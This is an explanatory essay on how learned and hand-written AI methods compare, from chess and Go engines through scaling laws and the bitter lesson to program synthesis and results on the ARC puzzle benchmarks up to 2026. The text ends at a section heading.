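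Deep Blue chose its moves by alpha-beta search, which looks for the move with the best guaranteed outcome and skips lines that cannot change the choice. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least one pawn ahead. It then examines move B and finds a reply that leaves it two pawns behind. It can skip the other replies to B, because B is already worse than A.

This approach did not work in Go because nobody could write a good enough evaluation function, so AlphaGo, from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, learned one. Its policy network trained on 30 million positions from human games and predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Its value network, which estimated who would win, trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself.

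A tree search combined the two networks. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the lines tried so far after that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and nine visits scores 0.54, while a move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and one visit scores 0.60, so the search tries the less explored move next. When the search reaches a new position, it evaluates that position and updates the averages along the path. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

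AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

AlphaGo Zero then did away with the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play and trained one network on the program's games against itself. After each game, they adjusted the weights to reduce

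(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's predicted result and z the actual one, while p is the network's probability for each move and π the probability that the search gave it. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network learns to imitate the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil.

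A larger version trained for 40 days. Its Elo ratings also show how much the search contributed during play. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, trained partly on human data | 4,858 |
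| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network that had learned from all those games was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading engine with a hand-written evaluation. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 44 ordinary processor cores. The two programs also used different kinds of search, so the match does not isolate the effect of the learned evaluation.

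Stockfish's change in August 2020 comes closer to a controlled experiment. Its developers kept the alpha-beta search but replaced the hand-written evaluation with a small network, trained on millions of positions that had each been evaluated by a search of moderate depth. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test between the two versions, in which the one with the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543. That is 63% of the points, or about 93 Elo. The new version won more games even though its network was slower to compute. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that it searched half as many positions per second as the old version.

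Experts spent years developing Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and tuning it over huge numbers of test games. A person could read it and see how much the program added for a safe king or subtracted for a weak pawn. The developers kept it alongside the neural network for a while, then removed it altogether in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024.

In 2026 the strongest chess engines all combine a learned evaluation with explicit search. Stockfish won its twelfth Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) season title in a row in April, beating the newcomer Reckless 59 to 41 in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero, is close behind. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on one widely used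 list. Networks that choose a move without tree search have reached grandmaster level but do not win engine championships.

These programs also still use human knowledge of chess. Stockfish 18's developers gave its network information about which pieces are under threat because this makes its evaluations more accurate. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) changed the design of Leela's network so that it could adapt to the ways pieces move across the board. In small test networks, this added 83 Elo compared with a standard way of encoding the squares. Leela was more than 100 Elo stronger with the full-size network than with an older network of similar size, and it has beaten Stockfish to several tournament titles with networks of this design. People now use their knowledge to choose the network's inputs and how its parts connect, and training sets the value of each pattern.

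### Where hand-written algorithms still lead

Learned systems replaced hand-built ones early in speech and vision, where the inputs are raw and noisy, recordings and photographs are plentiful, and every rule has many exceptions. Researchers used learning first to set the numerical parameters, then the features, and finally most of the structure. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling explains in Scientific American that symbols help a system carry knowledge from one situation to another but reduce accuracy in subjects where the rules have many exceptions.

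Learned systems have also replaced hand-built ones where the input has no noise, as in chess. Rules for judging a chess position have many exceptions. For example, a weak pawn may not matter if the attack on the king succeeds. Self-play can also generate as much training data as the available computing power allows. Still, Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation until eight years after AlexNet, because the evaluation was very fast and so allowed deeper search. Ordinary processors could quickly update the network that replaced it, because each move changes only a few of the network's inputs. Learned evaluation succeeded earlier in backgammon, where Gerald Tesauro's neural network was already playing close to the level of the best people in the early 1990s.

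Route planning is an exception because a road map is already a set of symbols, with junctions, roads and a travel time for each road. The best route is defined as the one with the smallest total travel time. Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, finds it by always extending the shortest route so far. Modern planners prepare the map in advance. One method, contraction hierarchies, from 2008, removes minor junctions one by one and adds a shortcut wherever the shortest route ran through the removed junction. It can then find the best route across western Europe, with about 18 million junctions, in under a millisecond. The answer is provably the shortest, so a neural network could not make this step more accurate.

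Travel times, however, depend on traffic, weather and the time of day, so Google Maps predicts them with a neural network. Its engineers reported in 2021 that this had cut the number of badly wrong arrival times by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. Route planning therefore combines learned estimates with a hand-written search, as Stockfish does.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, have a similar division. Hand-written algorithms parse and transform the program, because the output must behave exactly as the source program specifies and a single mistake can ruin it. But compilers also have to predict which transformations will help, such as when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code. In 2021 Google engineers replaced the hand-written rule for this choice in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, with a small neural network, and the resulting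 programs were up to 7% smaller. Hand-written code still inserts the copy, so a bad prediction can make the program larger or slower but not incorrect.

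## How deep networks turn data and computation into accuracy

In speech, vision and games, hand-built systems levelled off, while learned systems kept improving as people supplied more data and faster machines. Much of the difference arises because a learned system can improve more from a single mistake.

### A graded signal for every weight

The last layer of the network computes a score for each species and converts the scores into probabilities. With the loss described earlier, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the probability minus the target, which is 1 for the right species and 0 for the others. In the elm leaf example, the network gave elm a probability of 0.2. If it gave hazel 0.5 and wild cherry 0.3, the slopes are −0.8 for elm, 0.5 for hazel and 0.3 for wild cherry.

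The slope for a weight is the slope for the score it feeds into, multiplied by the output of the unit it comes from. If that output is 2 and the step size is 0.01, gradient descent raises the unit's weight for elm by 0.016 and lowers its weights for hazel and wild cherry by 0.010 and 0.006. These three changes alone raise the probability of elm from 0.200 to 0.208. Hazel is still the most probable answer, so the network's accuracy has not changed, but the loss has dropped from 1.61 to 1.57, and thousands of such steps change the answer.

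Backpropagation extends the calculation to the earlier layers. It finds the slopes for all the weights at once, using about twice as much computation as making the prediction. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so testing a change to each one separately would have taken 60 million predictions per photograph.

Suppose a rule base calls a leaf hazel if it has more than five hairs per square millimetre, and the elm leaf has eight. Raising the limit to six or seven makes no difference to this leaf. Raising it past eight corrects the answer but also changes the answer for every real hazel leaf with between five and eight hairs. Until the answer changes, nothing indicates whether the limit should go up or down, or whether another rule is at fault. At Digital, McDermott and an expert had to work that out by discussion, one fault at a time.

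Gradient descent needs a smooth loss. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, argue that current models need so much data and so many weights partly because both help smooth out sharp regions of the loss where small networks get stuck. They propose switching to symbolic computation in those regions and back to a network afterwards, though they present this as a research direction rather than a finished method.

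### No labels for the steps in between

A network can learn to identify plant species from photographs of leaves labelled only with species names. Nobody has to mark which leaves are toothed, because backpropagation calculates how each unit in the middle of the network affects the error in the final answer, and training adjusts the unit's weights to reduce that error. Language models need even less labelling because they train by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and the correct answer is already in the text. A page of 500 tokens therefore provides about 500 training examples.

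An engineer building a rule base has to name the intermediate steps before writing rules about them, which works only for steps that somebody can describe. Belle and Marcus point out that this approach suits raw images badly. By their count, a logical description of a black-and-white picture of 16 × 16 pixels would need 2^256 propositions, or about 10^77, to capture the pixel values. A deep network avoids this problem but is harder to read, because nobody has decided what its intermediate units should stand for.

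The outputs of a network's middle layers are often useful for other tasks. Suppose a pretrained vision network turns any photograph into 1,024 numbers. To classify a hundred plant species, an engineer can leave the network unchanged and train one new layer of 102,400 weights. This training may need only a few photographs per species. Classifiers for birds or skin diseases can use the same 1,024 numbers as input.

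Expert systems were harder to transfer. Stanford researchers reused MYCIN's inference engine in other fields, but they had to write new rules each time. Cyc's developers tried to write rules that would serve every task. Velasquez and colleagues make a similar case for knowledge graphs, which store facts separately from any one task so that people can reuse, read and extend them. They note that in an ordinary network the same weights encode both the knowledge and the task, which makes the two difficult to separate.

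### Arithmetic that suits the hardware

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and running it takes a million multiplications followed by additions. The multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. Engineers also process examples in batches. With 256 photographs in a batch, the chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it 256 times. This saves time because fetching a number often takes longer than multiplying it.

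Deep networks rely on matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly because they were built for video games, where the same arithmetic is applied to millions of points at once. Logical inference involves branching and irregular memory access, so these chips speed it up much less.

Neural networks suited the available hardware partly by luck. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better in general. Neural networks were invented decades before suitable machines existed. Some of deep learning's lead may therefore reflect what chip makers happened to build, although faster logic chips would not have solved the problem of deciding which rules to write.

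### The scaling law

The loss of a language model falls so regularly with size and data that researchers can predict it before training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss described earlier, averaged over the tokens in the text. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B / D^β is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

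*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values to four models. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations.

| Weights | Tokens | Operations | A / N^α | B / D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
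| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.357 | 0.066 | 2.240 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

A loss of 2.530 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens. For the largest model, the number is 7.1. The two middle rows use the same amount of computation, but the small model has far more data than it can use well, so its loss is higher. When size and data grow together, the first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.40, and the next lowers it by only 0.18.

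The original constants were wrong because Hoffmann's team used software that stopped before it reached the best fit, and they also rounded the constants in the published text. Their formula implied that the best use of computation was about 70 tokens per weight, but their other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio they used for their own model, Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the paper, fitted the formula again and got about 20 tokens per weight. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 1.92 and the new ones 1.97. The data term changes more, falling from 0.142 to 0.075, which makes extra data look less valuable.

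Later work has found faults in the formula itself. Adding the two terms implies that the benefit of more weights does not depend on the amount of data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing weights and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum predicts. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power reduced the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own training runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on another team's runs. The practical advice has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes that the recommended balance of weights and data holds under a range of changes to the analysis.

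A laboratory can use cheap experiments to forecast how far an expensive training run will reduce the loss, and so decide whether to pay for it. But it cannot predict from a lower loss which abilities the model will have.

### Is there a curve for symbolic systems?

A scaling law for a rule base would relate its error on a fixed test to the number of rules or the hours spent writing them. The records of the best-known systems do not include these measurements. XCON's accuracy figures from different years refer to different orders, because Digital's products changed as the system grew. Cyc had no public scores. Lenat's estimate for AM, about one discovery per heuristic, comes closest to such a law, but people had to write the heuristics.

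Symbolic search can also turn more computation into more skill. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had versions of his chess machine play each other at different search depths. The deeper version won consistently, although each extra level helped less than the one before. With alpha-beta search, each extra level multiplies the work in chess by about six. The program made these gains with explicit rules and a readable evaluation function, but faster machines did not improve that function because people had to write it.

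### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, turned this contrast into a general claim in a short essay of 2019, "The Bitter Lesson". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cost of computation keeps falling, so over the years researchers will have vastly more of it.
2. Search and learning can make use of that extra computation almost without limit.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to exploit more computation.
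4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods based on search and learning did overtake those based on human knowledge.
5. Researchers should therefore build general methods that can discover things for themselves, and stop building in what people have already discovered.

In 2025 Sutton told Nature, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake."

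The quotation is broader than Sutton's argument supports. He argues against hand-written knowledge, and a symbolic system can contain little of it. Search through explicit chess moves is symbolic, and search is one of his two general methods. His chess example, Deep Blue, combined enormous search with a hand-written evaluation function. The argument also depends on computation getting cheaper over time, and a hospital or factory that has little data and needs a working system this year cannot wait for that.

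### Replies to Sutton

One reply is that successful networks contain human knowledge too. AlexNet's designers, for example, built in convolution. Connecting every value in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels to every position in an output grid of the same size would take about 7.6 billion weights. A convolutional filter that looks at 3 × 3 pixels needs only 27, because the network reuses it at every position. Attention, the mechanism at the centre of language models, is also a design choice. It computes how much each token should draw on every other token. Belle and Marcus also cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose design includes geometric and biological constraints.

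These examples show that every network starts with some built-in structure, but later work partly supports Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers built a network that applied attention to image patches and had very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on 300 million. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped some of its predecessor's geometric machinery and was more accurate on many kinds of molecule. Built-in structure seems to substitute for data, and to help less as data becomes plentiful.

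Critics also object that Sutton chose favorable cases. All four come from fields with plentiful recordings, photographs or simulated games, and he leaves out route planning and compilers, where the main algorithms are still written by hand. Velasquez and colleagues offer AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, as a counterexample. It began by imitating 987,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, and a version trained without human data did worse than amateurs. Velasquez and colleagues concede that longer training might have closed the gap. The recordings were also data rather than rules, so AlphaStar is stronger evidence for using human examples than for using symbols.

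The objection with the most quantitative evidence concerns the resources deep learning uses. Velasquez and colleagues calculate that a human brain, running on 20 watts, uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in 18 years, while training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times as much. The comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain and the millions of people who can share one trained model. Their engineering examples are better evidence. A system for predicting the motion of off-road vehicles, with the physics of energy conservation built in, matched the best existing method with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. With further training, it beat that method by 46%.

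Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, described a similar reduction in training data to Nature. The task was to answer questions about coloured objects in a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A neural network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. Mao's combination of a network and a symbolic program needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

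In both examples, people already knew the right symbols: the laws of mechanics in one, and colours, materials and positions in the other. Where nobody can supply the symbols, they can't reduce the amount of data needed. Mao's figures also show why needing less data doesn't necessarily lead to a top score, since the pure network also reaches 99% with enough examples.

Other systems in the article save less computation than they seem to. One pairs a language model of 7 billion weights with a readable probabilistic model of 2 billion. Human judges preferred its text to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by more than 30% when the text had to obey logical constraints. But its builders distilled the probabilistic model from a trained language model, so the system also depends on the computation used for that training. Velasquez and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and hope that symbolic knowledge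 will eventually make the large models unnecessary.

### Better algorithms as well as more computation

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 suggest that added computation is not the only reason models have improved. On 22 November OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law with fixed constants predicts diminishing returns, so a steeper fall requires either a burst of extra computation or better methods. For example, a method that made each weight as useful as two would have the same effect as cutting the constant A by 21%.

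The data are not enough to tell which of these happened. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed scale-up then arrived along with two years of ordinary research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, an explanation Mowshowitz doubts.

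Anthropic's figures are more direct evidence for the role of algorithms. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous. In December 2026 he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and considers training computation an inadequate guide to what a model can do. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) observed that, because Kaplan said "most", the largest models may have used more.

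Much of the progress also came after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks such as writing code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of benchmark results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), but scored 127 and 149.

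Computation still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The effects of computation and better algorithms are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and help much only in large ones.

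The new figures are evidence against the crude version of the bitter lesson, which holds that progress comes only from bigger machines. They do not support hand-written knowledge, because better ways of training a network are general methods of the kind Sutton recommends. However, symbolic software does have a role in reinforcement learning, where programs that run tests or check proofs often produce the scores for code and mathematics.

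## Learning readable rules and programs by search

A computer can find rules for a symbolic system by generating candidates, testing each one on examples and keeping one that fits. The result can be as readable as a hand-written rule, and nobody has to interview an expert. But the number of candidates grows so fast with rule length that a plain search rarely gets beyond short rules.

### Inductive logic programming

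Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, learns rules in formal logic. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) explains that an ILP system starts from background facts, positive examples and negative examples. The system looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible.

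Suppose the task is to learn what a grandparent is. The background facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Carl and Dora. The two positive examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Carl and of Dora. The three negative examples are that Ann is not a grandparent of Bob, Bob is not a grandparent of Carl, and Carl is not a grandparent of Ann. A top-down search starts with a clause that accepts every pair of people, then adds conditions until the clause rejects the negative examples.

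| A is a grandparent of B if ... | Positives accepted (of 2) | Negatives accepted (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | 2 | 3 |
| A is a parent of B | 0 | 2 |
| A is a parent of some C | 2 | 2 |
| A is a parent of some C, and C is a parent of B | 2 | 0 |

The system returns the last clause, which it writes as

grandparent(A, B) :- parent(A, C), parent(C, B).

It learned this clause from five examples, and the clause works for any family. A bottom-up search would instead start from everything known about one positive example and replace names with variables until the clause also covered the other positive examples.

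Scientists have used inductive logic programming (ILP) in research. In 1992 an ILP system called Golem learned rules for using drugs' chemical structure to compare their activity. The Robot Scientist, a laboratory system for studying yeast genes, used ILP to form hypotheses and then ran the experiments to test them.

The grandparent search was easy because somebody had supplied the relation "parent". If the facts had listed only people's ages, no clause would have fitted. The user also has to limit how many variables and conditions a clause may contain, because otherwise the set of candidates is infinite. Cropper and Dumančić call choosing these limits a major challenge.

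Errors in the data cause more trouble. Suppose somebody records by mistake that Ann is not a grandparent of Dora. The background facts about Carl and Dora are identical, since both are children of Bob, so no clause about parents can accept one and reject the other. A system that has to fit every example must either fail to find a rule or write a clause that mentions Carl by name. A system that tolerates some errors can choose a shorter rule, but with five examples it has little basis for telling a mistake from a real exception. A neural network usually trains on thousands of examples, so one wrong label changes its weights only slightly.

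### Programs from examples in a spreadsheet

The same idea works for programs, and its best-known commercial success is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013. *Spreadsheet Programming using Examples* (Gulwani, 2016) illustrates the kind of problem FlashFill solves with an exchange from a help forum. A user wanted to extract "w5" from "300_w5_aniSh_c1_b", and a helper suggested a formula that takes two characters starting at the fifth. On the next cell, "300_w30_aniSh_c1_b", the formula returned "w3" instead of "w30", so the helper had to write a longer one that looked for the underscores.

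FlashFill does the helper's job. It works backwards from the output instead of trying programs one by one, and lists the ways each piece could have come from the input. In the first cell, "w5" starts at the fifth character, which is also the character after the first underscore. It ends at the sixth character, which is also the one before the second underscore. Combining either start with either end gives four programs. The second cell rules out the two that stop at the sixth character.

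The remaining two programs fit the examples but would give different outputs for a cell that began with "1200_". FlashFill therefore ranks the programs that fit and uses the most likely one. Real cells allow far more than four programs, so it stores them in a compact form that lists shared parts once. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, reports that the method took a fraction of a second on various benchmark examples.

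FlashFill succeeded in a narrow setting. Its language only manipulates text, the inputs are exact, and the user can check the filled column and correct any wrong cells. But Excel fills in the values without showing the program, so the program's readability does not help users. John Walkenbach, who wrote Excel textbooks, warned that most of the extracted data would be fine but users could easily miss the exceptions.

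### Why the search gets stuck

Suppose a language has 50 primitives, or built-in operations, and a program is a sequence of them. There are about 312 million (50⁵) programs of length 5 and about 10¹⁷ (50¹⁰) of length 10. A computer that tests a million programs a second would take about five minutes to test every program of length 5 and about 3,100 years to test every program of length 10. A thousand computers would cut the 3,100 years to about three, but adding one step to the program would multiply the time by 50.

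A smaller language makes the search faster, but may leave out an operation that the task needs. This trade-off affects the grid-puzzle solver in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026), which uses no neural network. Its language has 55 kinds of action, many of which take settings such as a colour or a distance, and its programs normally have at most five rules.

A signal that a candidate is close to correct would let the search skip most of the others. Gradient descent has such a signal, but program search often does not. Suppose the rule of a puzzle on a 10 × 10 grid is to move a vertical line three columns to the right. A program that moves the line two columns gets 20 cells wrong, ten where it drew the line and ten where the line should be. A program that does nothing also gets 20 cells wrong, even though the first program needs only one number changed and the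 second has to be written from scratch.

Favole and colleagues therefore compare the number, colour, shape and position of the objects in the two grids, as well as the individual cells. This gives the search more information, but people have to decide in advance what counts as an object.

### DreamCoder's cycle

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues built, makes the search easier in two ways. It adds new functions to its language so that useful programs become shorter, and it trains a neural network to suggest which functions to try first. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a cycle with three steps:

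1. **Solve tasks.** The system receives a set of tasks, each defined by a few examples, and searches for programs that solve them. It tries the programs it considers most probable first.
2. **Compress the solutions.** It looks for fragments that several solutions share. If turning a fragment into a function shortens the solutions by more than the function itself takes up, the function joins the library.
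3. **Train the network.** It builds random programs from the library, runs them to produce made-up tasks, and trains the network to predict from a task which functions its program uses. The tasks it has already solved serve as further training data.

The next cycle starts with a larger library and a better guide. Suppose a ten-step program uses the same four-step fragment twice. Once the fragment is a function, the program has four steps, and there are 51⁴, or about 6.8 million, candidates of that length. The computer in the earlier example could test them all in seven seconds.

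DreamCoder solved tasks in eight domains, including list processing, drawing and physics. On 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis contest, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. It also found 93% of 60 physical laws and equations, starting from general mathematical operations.

The cycle cannot start unless the first search solves at least one task, because otherwise there are no solutions to compress. People also chose the starting functions and supplied groups of related tasks with clean examples, so that useful fragments would recur. A person can follow the learned functions, but they have no names, and functions built on other functions take time to work out. The neural network is opaque, but it only affects the order of the search, and anyone can check the finished program without it.

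### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, looks ideal for program search. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger point out that every puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and that two to six examples are too few for ordinary deep learning.

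A brute-force search won the first ARC contest, in 2020. A competitor known as icecuber wrote more than a hundred grid transformations by hand and a program that tried short combinations of them, which solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles. According to Favole and colleagues, the record rose from 33% before the 2024 contest to 55.5% after it, and most of the 2024 entrants used neural networks. Many relied on test-time training, which *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes as a dominant approach. In this method, the network trains further on variations of the puzzle's own examples before it answers, and it can then output a grid without producing a program.

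Language models also made program search much more effective. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, scoring about 50% on a public set. Jeremy Berman had a language model repeatedly revise the best programs so far. He later replaced the Python with English instructions and scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the test. People can read these instructions, but a language model has to carry them out, so the step from instruction to answer is opaque again.

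ARC-AGI-2 drops the puzzles that brute force could solve. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. That December, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the contests, reported 24% for the best contest entry and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest winner scored 91.25%, even though contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware.

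Some top systems write programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. In this entry, several copies of an open language model independently write and test transformation programs. Another agent then inspects the solutions and may revise the answers. If it revises an answer, the program no longer fully explains that answer.

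*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with readable programs on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using the same language model for both. The model solved 93 puzzles when it could output the grids directly, and 68 when it had to write a program in a readable language of 91 functions. Programs also took more computation, scoring about as well with 5.16 model calls per puzzle as direct answers did with 1.39. With a newer model, the gap in puzzles solved grew to more than 30.

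The model found a program that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but on at least 38 of these the program it submitted gave a wrong answer on the test grid. Two to six examples are compatible with many rules, and people pick the intended one partly by a sense of what is natural. A language model's direct answers seem to reflect some of this sense, and more of it than the programs it writes. Programs did solve seven puzzles that direct answers missed. Because a program can be run on the examples, the search could also stop early and skip up to 49% of its permitted model calls.

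Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also ran their search without a language model, and it solved no puzzles. That result depends on the details of the search. Case and Danger's AlexNot, which has no neural network, solved 16 of the same 120 puzzles (13.33%) and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. Its search starts from hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting. That score is far below the state of the art, but about as good as the third-best contest entry of 2025. Combined with that year's winning neural system, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

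### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and memory. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

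The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which analyses an earlier version of Astra, shows that these notes are partly symbolic. One entry, "rotate=(49,18)", records where to click to rotate an object. Others list the lengths of moving parts or the next few actions. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders cannot read. The higher score therefore came with a less readable record, although the model also had more information to work with.

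In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its surroundings, but regrets that so little is known about how it does so. The model's notes are better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because with the standard harness they are its only memory between steps, but they do not show how the network arrived at a rule or chose a move.

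A harness can also require a readable program. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, which has a model write the mechanics of each game as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Games that scored below 80 got a second attempt with more reasoning, which accounts for some of the gain but hardly all of it. In a game, unlike in the grid puzzles, every move tests the program's predictions, so a wrong rule soon shows up.

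| System | Score | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber's search (2020) | 21%, ARC-AGI-1 | The whole program |
| Greenblatt's sampling (2024) | 50%, ARC-AGI-1, public set | A Python program for each puzzle |
| AlexNot (2026) | 13.33%, ARC-AGI-2, public set | The program and the method that found it |
| Frieder's agents (2026) | 87.22%, ARC-AGI-2 | Programs, though an agent may revise the answers |
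| GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 95.8%, ARC-AGI-2 | The answer grid, but no program |
| Schema with GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 95.35%, ARC-AGI-3, public set | A program of each game's mechanics |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness (2026) | 70.3%, ARC-AGI-3 | The moves and the model's notes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted harness (2026) | 100%, ARC-AGI-3 | The moves, but not the stored reasoning |

### Language models that propose programs

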